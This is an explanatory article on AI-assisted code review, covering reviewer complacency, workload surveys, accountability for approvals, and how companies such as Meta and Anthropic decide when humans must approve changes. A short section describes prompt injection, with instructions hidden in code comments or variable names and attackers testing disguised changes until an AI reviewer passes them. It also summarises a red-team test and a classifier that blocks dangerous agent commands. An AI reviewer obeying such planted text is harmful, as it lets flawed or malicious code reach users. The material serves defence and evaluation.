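People might write far fewer review comments because AI reviewers have taken over some of the comments that aren't about defects. In Bacchelli and Bird's sample, 86% of review comments weren't about defects. If an AI reviewer wrote half of those instead, people would write 43% fewer comments and still report every defect they had reported before. This is plausible given how many comments AI reviewers write. In the projects that Duma and colleagues used for their comparison, agents wrote 56% of the review comments even on human-written changes.

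Older tools seem to have had a similar effect. Xu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Wessel and colleagues, which found that after projects adopted simple review bots, they merged more pull requests, and maintainers and contributors communicated less. Those bots used fixed rules for tasks such as checking formatting, so they probably removed the need for some routine discussion.

If this is the whole explanation, we would expect people to write fewer comments on names and formatting but roughly as many on serious defects. None of these studies sorted human comments by those categories. He and colleagues counted a review as substantive if it contained any written comment, so a note about a typo counted as much as a warning about data loss.

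The explanation is probably right for some comments, but it doesn't account for why more pull requests at that company had no human review at all. It also doesn't rule out complacency, since reviewers who no longer need to look for small problems may read less closely and miss large ones.

### A trial that could settle it

To test whether reviewers skim more when they see an AI's comments, a company could plant known defects in code changes and randomly choose which reviewers see the comments. It would first run its AI reviewer several times on each faulty change to find defects that the AI consistently misses. The main result would be the share of these defects that people catch, which is *k* in the previous section's calculation.

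The company would then randomly assign its reviewers to one of three conditions for several months:

- **Visible.** Reviewers see the AI's comments when they open a pull request.
- **Hidden.** Reviewers know that the AI has checked the change, but they can't see its comments until they submit their own.
- **No AI.** The AI doesn't review the change, and reviewers know this.

Reviewers in all three groups would get a similar number of pull requests and a similar mix of human-written and AI-written code, so that workload and familiarity would be the same. Pull request authors would have to wait for the human review before acting on the AI's comments, so that all groups would read the same version of the code.

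If reviewers with hidden AI comments catch more defects than reviewers with visible ones, the comments are drawing attention away from other problems. If reviewers with no AI catch more than those with hidden comments, just knowing that an AI has checked the code makes reviewers less careful. If reviewers with visible comments write less but catch just as many defects, the harmless explanation is probably right.

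A trial of whether reviewers skim more should randomly assign people rather than individual pull requests, because complacency may take time to develop. Someone who sees the AI's comments on only half of their reviews might never start to depend on them. Meta randomly assigned engineers in a five-week trial of AI-written patches, so this design is possible at a large company, though five weeks may be too short to detect a change in habits.

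Reviewers would have to agree to the trial, and an automatic block would have to stop the planted defects from merging. Reviewers would probably be more alert if they knew that some changes contained planted defects, so the trial might underestimate complacency.

The trial would also have to be much larger than the 29-developer experiment. If one group catches 50% of the planted defects and the other catches 40%, each group would need about 390 planted defects for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by a standard calculation. If each reviewer gets one planted defect a week for ten weeks, that is about 40 reviewers per group, and somewhat more in practice because results from the same person tend to be similar. A company with several hundred engineers, like the one He and colleagues studied, could probably run the trial on its own.

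## Effects on speed, workload and shared knowledge

Many developers who use AI reviewers say their reviews have become faster and better, but many also say they are struggling to keep up with the pull requests they have to review.

### Good ratings, long queues

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and, in July and August 2026, collected 2,590 survey responses from others there. Of the survey respondents, 82% had used AI to review code, and 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing.

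Of those who answered, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made quality worse. On speed, 68% said it had made them faster and 11% said slower. But 62% agreed that keeping up with reviews had been difficult over the previous six weeks, while 18% disagreed. More than half (56%) found it harder than before authors began writing code with AI.

The researchers did not find that people who used AI for review, or saw more AI comments, had less trouble keeping up. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

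This doesn't show that the tools have no effect, because the busiest people may be the most likely to adopt them. One interviewee wrote his own review agent when he realised he "could be spending 8 hours a day on nothing but code reviews". Suppose Ana reviews ten pull requests a week without AI and rates the difficulty 2 out of 5. Ben reviews 40 and would rate the difficulty 5 without AI, but with it he rates it 4. A survey would show that Ben, the AI user, finds reviewing harder than Ana does, even though the tool helped him.

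The company also had almost no comparison group, since only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review. If a bot comments on everyone's pull requests and saves each person an hour, comparing heavy and light users won't reveal the saving. People might also spend the saved time reviewing more changes and feel just as far behind.

The favourable ratings have a similar weakness, because respondents had to guess how their reviews would have gone without AI. The survey does show that AI review wasn't enough to clear the backlog at this company, even though nearly everyone had it.

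Newman and colleagues also asked how often people worried, after relying on an AI review, that they hadn't looked at the pull request closely enough themselves, and 46% of those who answered said at least half the time. The survey had 2,590 respondents, but this question went only to those with experience of AI review whom the survey had randomly assigned to its section on AI tools. Between 963 and 1,214 people answered each question about problems with those tools. Developers suggested useful remedies for several of the most serious problems, such as inaccurate or long-winded comments, but none for over-reliance.

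### Slower closing times at Beko

An earlier study, *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024), measured how long pull requests stayed open at Beko, a home-appliance company, before and after it introduced an AI reviewer based on GPT-4. The study covered 4,335 pull requests from three software projects, including 1,568 from after the tool's introduction.

Beko required developers to label each comment with what they had done about it. They marked 73.8% of the AI's comments as resolved, meaning they had made the suggested change, and 21.3% as wrong or impossible to implement. The share marked resolved ranged from 55% to 90% across the projects. As on GitHub, some "resolved" labels may be misleading.

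| Project | Average time to close, before and after | Human comments per pull request, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Online sales portal for businesses | 2 h 48 min → 4 h 38 min | 0.14 → 0.29 |
| Enterprise management platform | 6 h 6 min → 3 h 7 min | 0.37 → 0.08 |
| AI solutions hub | 20 h 22 min → 30 h 51 min | 0.50 → 0.49 |
| All three | 5 h 52 min → 8 h 20 min | 0.31 → 0.28 |

Cihan and colleagues suggest that pull requests stayed open longer because developers had to deal with the AI's comments as well as those from human reviewers. The one project where pull requests closed faster also lost most of its human comments. The AI may have made those comments unnecessary, or people may have reviewed less carefully.

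The comparison is weak evidence that the tool caused the slowdown. Much of the data came from the summer, when many developers were on holiday, and there was no similar group of projects without the tool. The labelling rule, which Beko introduced after the AI reviewer, may also have added delay.

Ten of the 22 developers who answered a general survey thought the tool had sped up development, and three thought it had slowed development down. Fourteen saw a minor improvement in code quality. Developers complained that the tool made suggestions outside the scope of the task and reported mistakes that weren't real. Each fix also triggered a new review, which one developer said was often redundant. Another feared that reviewers would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

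Today's models find more bugs and raise fewer false alarms than GPT-4 did, so a current tool might slow a team down less. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (2026) describes a year in which Atlassian used its AI reviewer in more than 1,900 of its repositories. The median time to complete a pull request fell by 30.8%, and human-written comments fell by 35.6%. Atlassian was evaluating its own tool, and the fall in comments has the same two possible explanations as at Beko.

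Some of the complaints from Beko are still common. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 53% said that AI comments were too long or complex at least half the time. The figure was 42% for comments that weren't worth making and 54% for comments that missed important issues.

### Why review time moves

When an AI reviewer comments on a pull request, the author has to read each comment, decide whether it is right, and either change the code or explain why not. The human reviewer then has to check the code, the AI's comments and any changes the author made in response. At Beko, the AI left an average of 3.65 comments per pull request, about 12 times as many as people left before the company introduced it. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 89% of people who answered a question about AI comments on pull requests they reviewed said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant.

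Suppose that, without AI, a colleague spends 20 minutes reviewing a change and reports two problems, and the author spends five minutes on each, for a total of 30 minutes. If an AI reviewer reports the same two problems and two others, the author spends 20 minutes on the four comments. The colleague saves six minutes by not having to write up the two problems but spends two minutes checking each AI comment, so the colleague's review takes 22 minutes and the total rises to 42. The additional 12 minutes are probably well spent if the two extra comments are about real bugs, but wasted if they are false alarms.

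The change might still merge sooner, because its author gets the AI's comments within minutes and can fix the problems while waiting hours for a colleague. The studies at Beko and Atlassian measured how long pull requests took from start to finish, so neither shows how much working time people saved or lost.

Review can also become the bottleneck when AI speeds up only writing code. At the company that set out to double its output, He and colleagues found that AI-written changes took about 22% longer from first commit to completion than comparable ones by the same author. They didn't go through more rounds of review, so extra corrections probably don't explain the delay. Reviews with written comments never returned to their earlier speed. The company's target for merged pull requests didn't measure these delays.

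### What developers found most useful

Newman and colleagues asked developers which strategies had helped most. The highest-rated strategy for using AI reviewers was to have authors run an AI review before asking a person to look at the change. About 69% had used this or seen others use it. The second was to run several AI passes or agents on the same pull request. Yang and colleagues' benchmark suggests that this is an expensive way to find a few more bugs, so a high rating doesn't prove that a strategy works well.

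A separate question covered other changes to the way teams work. These were the five most popular answers:

| Strategy | Had used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Give reviewers more context on the author's intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| Document unwritten knowledge about the codebase | 40% | 19% |
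| Have managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Ask for review only when the change is ready | 41% | 15% |

People chose from strategies they had used or seen, so common strategies had an advantage. Even so, more than half of the people who had seen managers' support for reviewing put it in their top two.

Having authors review a change with AI before submitting it moves work back to the people who know the change best. If the developer who wrote the online shop's delivery fix has already dealt with the AI's comments, her colleague has less to read. This works only if authors do it, so one engineering manager reruns the AI review on submitted changes to check. Newman and colleagues warn that reviewing before submission may not be enough to free reviewers for larger questions, because authors and reviewers look at code from different perspectives.

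### How shallow reading could weaken a team

Even if AI review saves time and catches bugs, a team may lose some of the other benefits of people reading each other's code. Agarwal and colleagues propose a theory of how this could happen, based on 3,100 articles and forum threads.

When reviewers have too many changes to read, they skim. A colleague who skims the delivery fix doesn't learn how the rule works, so he can't easily repair it when the author is away. Even if he approved the code, he doesn't feel responsible for it. One practitioner argues that nobody owns code when no human has deeply reviewed its logic.

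Junior developers then get fewer detailed comments from experienced colleagues, so they learn less and have a weaker understanding of the code they review. The team accumulates code that it relies on but doesn't understand, which the researchers call comprehension debt. Reviewers also get less practice at careful reading and know less about the code they are judging, so their next reviews are worse and the cycle repeats. In the theory, relying on automated review can also do some of this damage directly, by replacing conversations between colleagues.

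This theory is built from opinion. The sources include companies with products to sell, and some of the text may be AI-generated. A language model labelled the claims in the documents, and the researchers decided which causes and effects to connect. They describe the theory as proposed and not validated, and widespread belief in a link is only weak evidence that it exists.

Newman and colleagues' survey supports part of the chain. Of 322 respondents, 62% agreed that review now feels less like an opportunity for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. Half said review had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches, while 28% disagreed. One interviewee felt he was no longer teaching engineers and was "just a pass through back to these LLMs".

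The survey gives less support to the idea that people are losing their understanding of the codebase. About 43% said review had become less valuable for maintaining that understanding and 38% disagreed, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. At Beko, eight of the 22 developers thought the AI reviewer had improved knowledge sharing, nine saw no effect, and nobody reported harm. A controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found that code written with AI help was no harder for later developers to build on. That experiment tested AI-assisted writing rather than review, though, so developers might still struggle with code that nobody reviewed properly.

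These surveys collected people's impressions and didn't test their knowledge. A month after reviewers approve a change, a team could ask them to explain, without AI help, how it works. This would resemble the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose. Comparing results from teams with and without AI reviewers would show whether the tools make a difference.

### Routine checks for AI, design for people

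AI could help by handling small errors and style, so that people can consider whether a change solves the right problem and fits the rest of the system. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards such questions and 14% disagreed. One interviewee expected that automating lower-level review would allow "much richer higher-level review". People and AI agents had different strengths in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, which suggests that they could divide the work.

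Some reviewers made this shift because they trusted AI to catch the small problems, but others had too much code to read it all. More than half of respondents (56%) said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. Newman and colleagues suggest this is partly because the purpose of AI-written changes is often unclear. Code authors also discussed design with them less in advance, according to 44% of respondents, while 20% disagreed. Some of the extra attention to design may therefore be work that used to happen before anyone wrote the code.

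In Agarwal and colleagues' theory, reviewers who concentrate on intent and architecture also risk understanding less of how the code works, however careful they are. One practitioner wrote, "We are not reviewing the recipe. We are tasting the dish." In the delivery example, a reviewer who asks where else the shop promises free delivery might find the mobile app's copy of the rule but not notice that the program rounds a £50 basket down to £49.99.

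Having people stop reading line by line makes most sense where the AI reviewer reliably catches small errors. Yang and colleagues found that recall was lower on private code than on open-source code, so a company should measure recall on its own changes before telling people to make this shift.

### What reviewers now ask of authors

AI lets an author produce a change quickly without understanding it, which leaves the reviewer to work out what it does and whether it is safe. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, the October 2026 survey of 239 practitioners, calls this extra work "reviewability debt". One respondent described a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

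Most respondents said they required something more from authors before starting to review an AI-written change:

- **Passing tests.** 66.5% wanted the automated checks to pass first.
- **A clear description.** 56.9% wanted to know what the change was for.
- **A known maintainer.** 41.8% wanted evidence that a particular person would look after the code.

Only 19.2% of respondents said they applied the same criteria to all changes. A vague or generic AI-written description was the most common reason to postpone or skip a review, chosen by 64.9%. About half chose very large changes that the author hadn't split up, and a similar share chose changes in behaviour that came without tests.

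When a refactoring claimed to leave behaviour unchanged and the tests passed, 52.3% of respondents said they would be likely to accept it without further explanation if a person had written it, compared with 19.7% if AI had. Part of this gap may come from the survey's design, because the question about human-written changes always came first and the AI question put more emphasis on explanation.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* reports that 61.1% of the same people required more evidence for AI-written changes. If part of a change remained uncertain and they had no time to check it, 43.9% would block an AI-written change and 19.4% would block a human-written one. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause for 29.3% when the change was AI-written and 14.6% when it was human-written. People were reporting what they do or would do, and they may be less strict in practice when short of time.

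Respondents also proposed rules for their teams. In a third of the 171 usable answers, they asked for evidence suited to the type of change, such as a plan for undoing a database update or screenshots of a new page. Others wanted to limit how many AI-written pull requests one person can have open.

Such rules could shut out newcomers, who have no track record. When respondents suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI output and might not stay to maintain it, 55.6% would first ask the person to show that they understood the change. Only 12.6% would close a pull request that looked like unedited AI output. While 82.4% called a professional response to feedback highly influential, only 23.4% said the same of an active GitHub profile.

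A good description is no longer strong evidence that the author understands the code, because AI can write the description too. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 47% said descriptions lacking necessary context had become less common since authors began using AI, and 20% said more common. But 49% said authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change when asked, and 26% said less often. For the delivery fix, a reviewer could ask which basket totals the author tried and where else the rule applies. An author who had checked only the website would then have to look at the mobile app before a colleague spent time on the review.

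## Who should give the final approval

The online shop's team could let an AI reviewer approve the delivery fix by itself, or require a colleague to approve it too. "Final approval" covers three jobs, and different people can do them:

- **Reading last.** Someone reads the finished code after all the edits and comments.
- **Blocking.** Someone can stop the change from merging.
- **Answering for it.** Someone has to explain the change and put it right if it goes wrong.

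Meta's RADAR system, which Adams and colleagues describe, separates reading a change from the power to block it. When RADAR clears an engineer's change to merge at once, a colleague may read the code afterwards but can't block the merge. Changes from Meta's bots wait for a set time after RADAR approves them, and a person can reject them during the wait even if nobody has read them.

### Someone has to answer for the change

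In May 2026, Linux kernel developers argued over whether an AI tool can give a "Reviewed-by" tag, a line recording with a patch the name of a reviewer who is satisfied with it. Sashiko, the AI reviewer whose false alarms had already divided the developers, posted one. The next day a maintainer, Kozlowski (2026), objected in *Stop false review statements* that a bot can't make the statement the tag stands for. He wrote that a tool is no more a reviewer than a hammer is, and quoted the kernel's rules, which call the tag "a statement of opinion" and have the reviewer declare "I state that".

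Guenter Roeck, another maintainer, replied that the kernel had a policy on AI contributions but no rule against AI tags. He trusted Sashiko's feedback significantly more than human reviews, partly because it had found real bugs in patches that already had tags from people. Kozlowski thought 80% to 90% of Sashiko's findings were false, while Roeck thought 80% to 90% were true, but neither gave a count.

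Roeck and Kozlowski wanted different things from the tag, so a count wouldn't have settled their argument. Roeck wanted evidence that the code is good, which an accurate AI can supply. Kozlowski wanted a person to give their word, and said the quality of Sashiko's reviews mattered less. Laurent Pinchart, a third developer, pointed out that maintainers already trust some people's tags more than others'. A beginner's tag may be worth little at first, but beginners learn from the replies they get, and he argued that bots don't.

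The best reply is that the person accountable for a change doesn't have to be its reviewer. The Claude Code team's account of its process, by Wang, makes the person who merges a change responsible for it, with the heading "You land it, you own it". Many engineers seem to agree, since far more people in the LeadDev survey held the person who asked for an AI-written change accountable than the person who approved it.

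Making authors answer for their own changes does not provide an independent check. A dishonest employee could redirect refunds to their own account, and a careless one could do nearly as much damage. Meta does not use RADAR on code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on companies' financial records. Accountability is therefore a good reason to require a second person's approval for code that handles money or legal duties, but a much weaker reason to require it for a spelling correction.

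### People may catch what the AI misses

The best AI reviewer in Yang and colleagues' benchmark missed 28% of the known bugs. If a person then caught a third of those, about nine more bugs in every hundred would never reach users. The person may also know things that aren't in the code, such as what the shop's advertisements promise.

But human review is only worth the time if it finds some of the remaining problems, and on simple changes it may find almost none. Domain experts at Meta examined every production incident that RADAR-reviewed changes had caused. They seem to have concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them, although the wording in Adams and colleagues' paper is unclear. The experts were also judging in hindsight, and they work for the company that runs RADAR. Their conclusion covers the low-risk changes that RADAR accepts, so a team can't use it to decide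 whether to drop human review of a payment rule.

### An AI reviewer can be swayed

A confident description of a code change can alter an AI reviewer's verdict, and an author's mistaken reply may do the same. An attacker can hide instructions to the AI in a code comment or variable name, which is called prompt injection. The attacker could also privately test many disguised versions of a change on the same model and submit only the one that passes, which isn't possible with a human colleague.

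People can be misled too, though, and defences for AI are improving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. The testers planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents would read, such as web pages. They ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against any of three Claude models with Anthropic's protections on. The attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in the closest equivalent mode of OpenAI's Codex.

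Those attacks tried to make an agent do something harmful, such as leak data. Persuading a reviewer to pass a subtle bug might be easier, because the reviewer only has to overlook it.

### The writer and the reviewer may share blind spots

If the same model writes the code and reviews it, it may make the same mistake twice. The developer paddo, who criticised Anthropic for using only Claude reviewers, reports that in his own trials Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. Having five copies of Opus vote on that change would not have helped.

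Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this is a general problem. GPT-5.6 Sol found about 57% of the bugs in a single review. If its reviews had missed bugs independently of one another, five of them together would have found over 98% (1 − 0.43⁵). Pooling five reviews raised recall to only about 62%. Even allowing for correct findings lost in the merging, the five reviews evidently missed many of the same bugs.

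Teams can get a different view of the code from a human reviewer or from tests. For example, a test with a basket of exactly £50 gives the same result regardless of how a model handled the delivery rule. A second model may also help, though the evidence is mixed. A human reviewer isn't fully independent of the AI either, because people struggle with many of the bugs it misses.

### A team has to understand its own code

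When software breaks, somebody has to know roughly where to look. Requiring a colleague's approval means at least two people have seen each change. InfoQ reports that nobody on the Claude Code team, where Claude writes about 90% of the code, keeps a complete mental model of the codebase.

Others reply that approving changes is an unreliable way to learn, especially for reviewers who skim, and that nobody in a large company understood all its code before AI either. AI can also explain code when someone needs to change it. In *The End of Code Review*, Martin Monperrus of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm argues that such explanations are richer than an engineer's rushed comments. He concedes that teams could lose the informal conversations that pass on culture and unwritten knowledge, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace them.

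Adams and colleagues analyzed who reviews whose code at Meta. They judge that the time RADAR saves is currently worth the lost learning, because the changes it handles differ from those people usually review, but they warn that this could change as RADAR takes on more. A team would probably lose little if nobody read the removal of unused code, but it would lose more if only an AI had read the rules for charging customers.

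### The case for ending mandatory human review

Monperrus argues that teams should stop requiring human review for most changes. His case has three steps:

1. AI agents can do everything review is for, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge, at lower cost than people.
2. Having agents write code and people review it doesn't work. AI-written code looks plausible, so people approve it because the tests pass, and the queue grows as the agents get faster.
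3. A human review costs as much as ever, but finds less as AI reviewers improve. For routine changes, he thinks it has already stopped being worth the cost.

The paper has no new data and offers little support for the first step. Much of that support concerns how well agents fix bugs that somebody has already reported, which is a different skill from finding unreported ones. Monperrus also calls AI reviews "deterministic", although models often give different verdicts on the same code. He says reviewing takes 10% to 15% of developers' working hours and cites Sadowski and colleagues' study of Google, but the median in that study was 2.6 hours a week, or less than 7% of a 40-hour week.

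The second step is stronger, because an approval given without reading protects no one. Suppose the shop's colleague sees the tests pass and approves the delivery fix after five seconds. Customers who use the mobile app still pay for delivery. The author believes a second person has checked the work, and the company has an approver on record but no additional person who can explain the code. The team would be better off knowing that no one else had read the change, because it could then add tests or release the change slowly.

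Nobody knows how many approvals are given without a careful reading, because an approval without comments doesn't show whether anyone read the code. When Anthropic launched its Code Review product, it said customers had told it that reviewers skim many pull requests instead of reading them closely. Anthropic had a commercial interest in reporting this, but the developers in Newman and colleagues' survey described similar worries. Requiring human approval for every change may make skimming worse, because reviewers must divide the same few hours among more changes.

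Monperrus considers five objections:

- **AI can miss defects and approve the code anyway.** He would require several agents to agree, and train them to admit uncertainty. Agreement adds little when the agents miss the same bugs.
- **The same kind of model may write a security flaw and then overlook it.** He would have models that specialise in security check for flaws.
- **Attackers can use prompt injection.** He accepts that no defence fully solves this and that human reviewers don't face it.
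- **Only people can judge whether a change fits the system's long-term design.** He replies that reviewers of single changes seldom do this anyway, and that it belongs in design documents and separate design reviews. That is reasonable for teams that hold such reviews, but many of the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed said authors now discuss design with them less in advance.
- **Ethical questions need human judgement and a named decision-maker.** A change might record more about customers than they would expect, for example. Monperrus would deal with this when setting requirements and after release, and have agents pass doubtful cases to people. This relies on the agent noticing that a case is doubtful, which is exactly what the objection questions.

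Despite his paper's title, Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable. He would also keep it for changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. That last exception could cover many changes, since code seldom records what a company has promised its customers. Monperrus and the defenders of human review therefore disagree mainly about how many changes need a person's approval.

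### When people approved dangerous commands

Anthropic has compared human approvers with an AI on a related task. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the developer for permission before running a command. In auto mode, an AI classifier decides instead, and blocks commands that look destructive or reach outside the developer's own environment.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.) The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. The published totals imply this breakdown:

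| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped only six more dangerous commands than auto mode alone, about 5% of those it missed. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

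These results count against relying on people to click "approve" all day, but code review differs in several ways. A developer may get dozens or hundreds of permission requests a day in the middle of other work, whereas a reviewer can set aside time for a pull request. A dangerous command often looks dangerous by itself because it deletes or uploads something, but a bug may depend on code elsewhere or on what the company intended. A classifier good at spotting dangerous commands could therefore still be poor at spotting a wrong delivery rule. The testers also didn't own the project and wouldn't have to repair it.

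Other figures from Anthropic suggest that people pay more attention to decisions that warrant it. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission requests, but 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work. Users surely reject some plans as a matter of taste, but they must at least have read them. Pull requests probably get a level of attention between the two, closer to that of permission requests when the reviewer has thirty pull requests waiting.

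Anthropic sells Claude Code and had already decided to make auto mode the default when it published the study. The company reports how many dangerous commands auto mode blocked, but not how many safe ones it blocked. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### A person who decides whether the AI's review is enough

Between a human approval for every change and none at all, a team can have people approve only some changes. An early proposal came from Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*. It works like this:

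1. An AI reviews every change and suggests corrections.
2. The author decides what to do about the suggestions and makes the edits. The AI never edits the code itself, so a person stays accountable for it.
3. The AI reviews the new version. This repeats until it has no more suggestions or reaches a limit that the organisation sets.
4. A person called the "Review Responsible" considers how critical and complex the change is, and decides whether the AI's review is enough.
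5. If it is, the change merges. Otherwise, human reviewers read it and can send it back to the start.

The researchers wanted a person involved because the AI wasn't reliable. GPT-4o was the better of their two models on a mixed set of 492 short programs, and it correctly judged whether a program worked 68.5% of the time. Today's models are far better, so that figure is no longer a reason to adopt their process.

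The idea of separating the two decisions has lasted better. Judging how much harm a change like the delivery fix could do is quicker than checking whether it is correct, so one experienced person could sort many changes in an hour. But that person still has to look at every change, and could end up clicking through them much as Anthropic's testers did.

### How the Claude Code team sets the number of approvers

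The Claude Code team gives the sorting to a classifier. Wang describes the path of a typical change:

1. Before the pull request exists, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reads the diff in a fresh session.
2. Once the author submits the pull request, automated checks run on it. A failure blocks the merge.
3. AI agents look for bugs, and a separate AI review looks for security problems. An open finding from either one blocks the merge.
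4. A classifier rates the risk and requires zero, one or two human approvals. Some files always need a person, whatever the rating.
5. The checks run again on the latest version of the shared code with the change added.
6. Anthropic's employees use the new version first, and it then goes out to customers in stages. The author and an engineer on call watch for trouble and can switch a feature off or undo the change.

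paddo's summary of the process adds that the files that always need a person include billing, the program's automatic updater and the settings for the automated checks. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. The AI reviewer also stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink, a limit the team added after one pull request went through more than 50 rounds overnight. The team turns every past incident into a test for the reviewer, and drops any change to the reviewer's model or instructions that doesn't raise its score.

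The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. So a change with "a human in the loop" may have been read by no person other than its author. An AI usually reads the change last, but both AI findings and people can block a merge. The person who merges the change is responsible for the result.

If Wang's figures for June to September 2026 mean that merged pull requests exactly doubled and the share reverted (undone) fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts rose by about 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). A change merged in September was less likely to need undoing than one merged in June, but users may have encountered as many bad changes as before.

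A revert rate also misses several kinds of harm. It doesn't count bugs that developers fix with a new change or faulty features that the team switches off. Like the measures He and colleagues used, it also misses unnoticed bugs and declining maintainability. The rate can fall just because the work has changed, for example if agents submit thousands of tiny, safe edits while the riskier changes get no better. Changes merged in September may also have had less time to go wrong.

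The team tracks incidents as well as reverts, which strengthens the evidence. But Anthropic sells the AI reviewer it describes, and it had no similar team working without the process for comparison. The figures show that a team can cut back human reading without an obvious rise in reverts, at least for a few months and with staged releases and quick repairs to limit the damage.

### What Meta's safety record can show

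Meta's figures cover far more changes. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. RADAR-reviewed changes were a third as likely as other changes to be reverted and one fiftieth as likely to cause a production incident.

Most of that difference could arise because RADAR takes only changes that look safe. In an example in the paper, Meta's risk score flags 10% of changes, and these include 60% of the changes that cause incidents. The other 90% include the remaining 40%. A flagged change is therefore about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, whoever reviews it. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't assign changes to RADAR at random. To test whether human review still helps, Meta could send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers as well.

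Meta also expanded the range of changes that could qualify from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. The researchers write that this did not reduce safety, but they give only one overall incident rate, not separate rates for before and after the expansion.

One of RADAR's rules would also suit smaller companies. An automated task, such as deleting unused code, can merge its changes without human review only after 60 days with no production incidents, few reverts and few rejections by people. Meta also limits how many changes each task can merge in a day, and permanently bars some tasks that have caused incidents.

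### Sorting three one-line changes

The online shop could sort its own changes by how much harm a mistake would do and how easily the team could undo it. Each of these three changes edits a single line:

| Change | If it is wrong | Noticing and undoing it | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "recieve" on the help page | A customer sees a typo | Easy to fix at any time | None |
| Waive the delivery charge at £50 or more | The shop overcharges customers or loses money | Complaints may take days, and the shop has to send refunds | One, from someone who knows what the shop promised |
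| Alter the check that keeps a customer logged in | A stranger can open someone's account | Perhaps nobody notices, and the shop can't take back stolen data | Two, including someone who knows security |

Approval requirements should depend on what a change affects, not how many lines it has. Fixed rules should come first, so that any change to the payment or login files needs a person's approval, even if the description calls it a typo. The classifier can then require more approvals than the rules do, but never fewer. It also has to take the text's meaning into account. Changing "orders over £50" to "orders of £50 or more" on the help page edits only words, but it makes customers a new promise, so someone should approve it.

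Suppose the team merges 100 changes a week, of which 60 are like the typo, 30 like the delivery rule and 10 like the login check. One human approval for each change would take 100 readings. If the team sorts changes by risk, people skip the typo-type changes, read each delivery-type change once and read each login-type change twice instead of once, which takes 50 readings.

The saving depends on the classifier. If it wrongly lets through one in 20 of the 40 riskier changes each week, two merge without a human reading them. The team couldn't identify these from its approval records, because they look the same as changes that didn't need a human reviewer. It could have someone read a random tenth of the unreviewed changes afterwards and count how many should have gone to a person.

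### What current products allow

GitHub has the most permissive rule of the products described here, because a team can let Copilot's approval count towards merging. If a project requires two approvals, at least one must still come from a person or another tool. A team could allow Copilot's approval to count for its help pages but not for its payment code.

Anthropic gives AI review less authority in the product it sells than in its own work. Findings from its Code Review product neither approve nor block a pull request, while unresolved findings block merges on the Claude Code team. *AI in the PR review loop*, Anthropic's lesson for customers, tells teams to require approval from a code owner, the person or group responsible for the affected files. People should then focus on whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable.

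Newer tools also act on reviews. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests on GitHub, as a beta in late November. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) explains how a developer can use the command "/ship" to hand an agent the work that follows a pull request. The agent can fix failed checks, respond to review comments and resolve conflicts with other people's changes. It may already have updated the code once by the time the developer returns.

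Letting agents edit open pull requests saves authors from many small interruptions. But if an agent edits a fix after a colleague approves it, the colleague hasn't read the code that gets merged. Teams that allow these edits should cancel human approvals when new commits arrive, as GitHub does with Copilot's approvals, at least for files that they want a person to read last.
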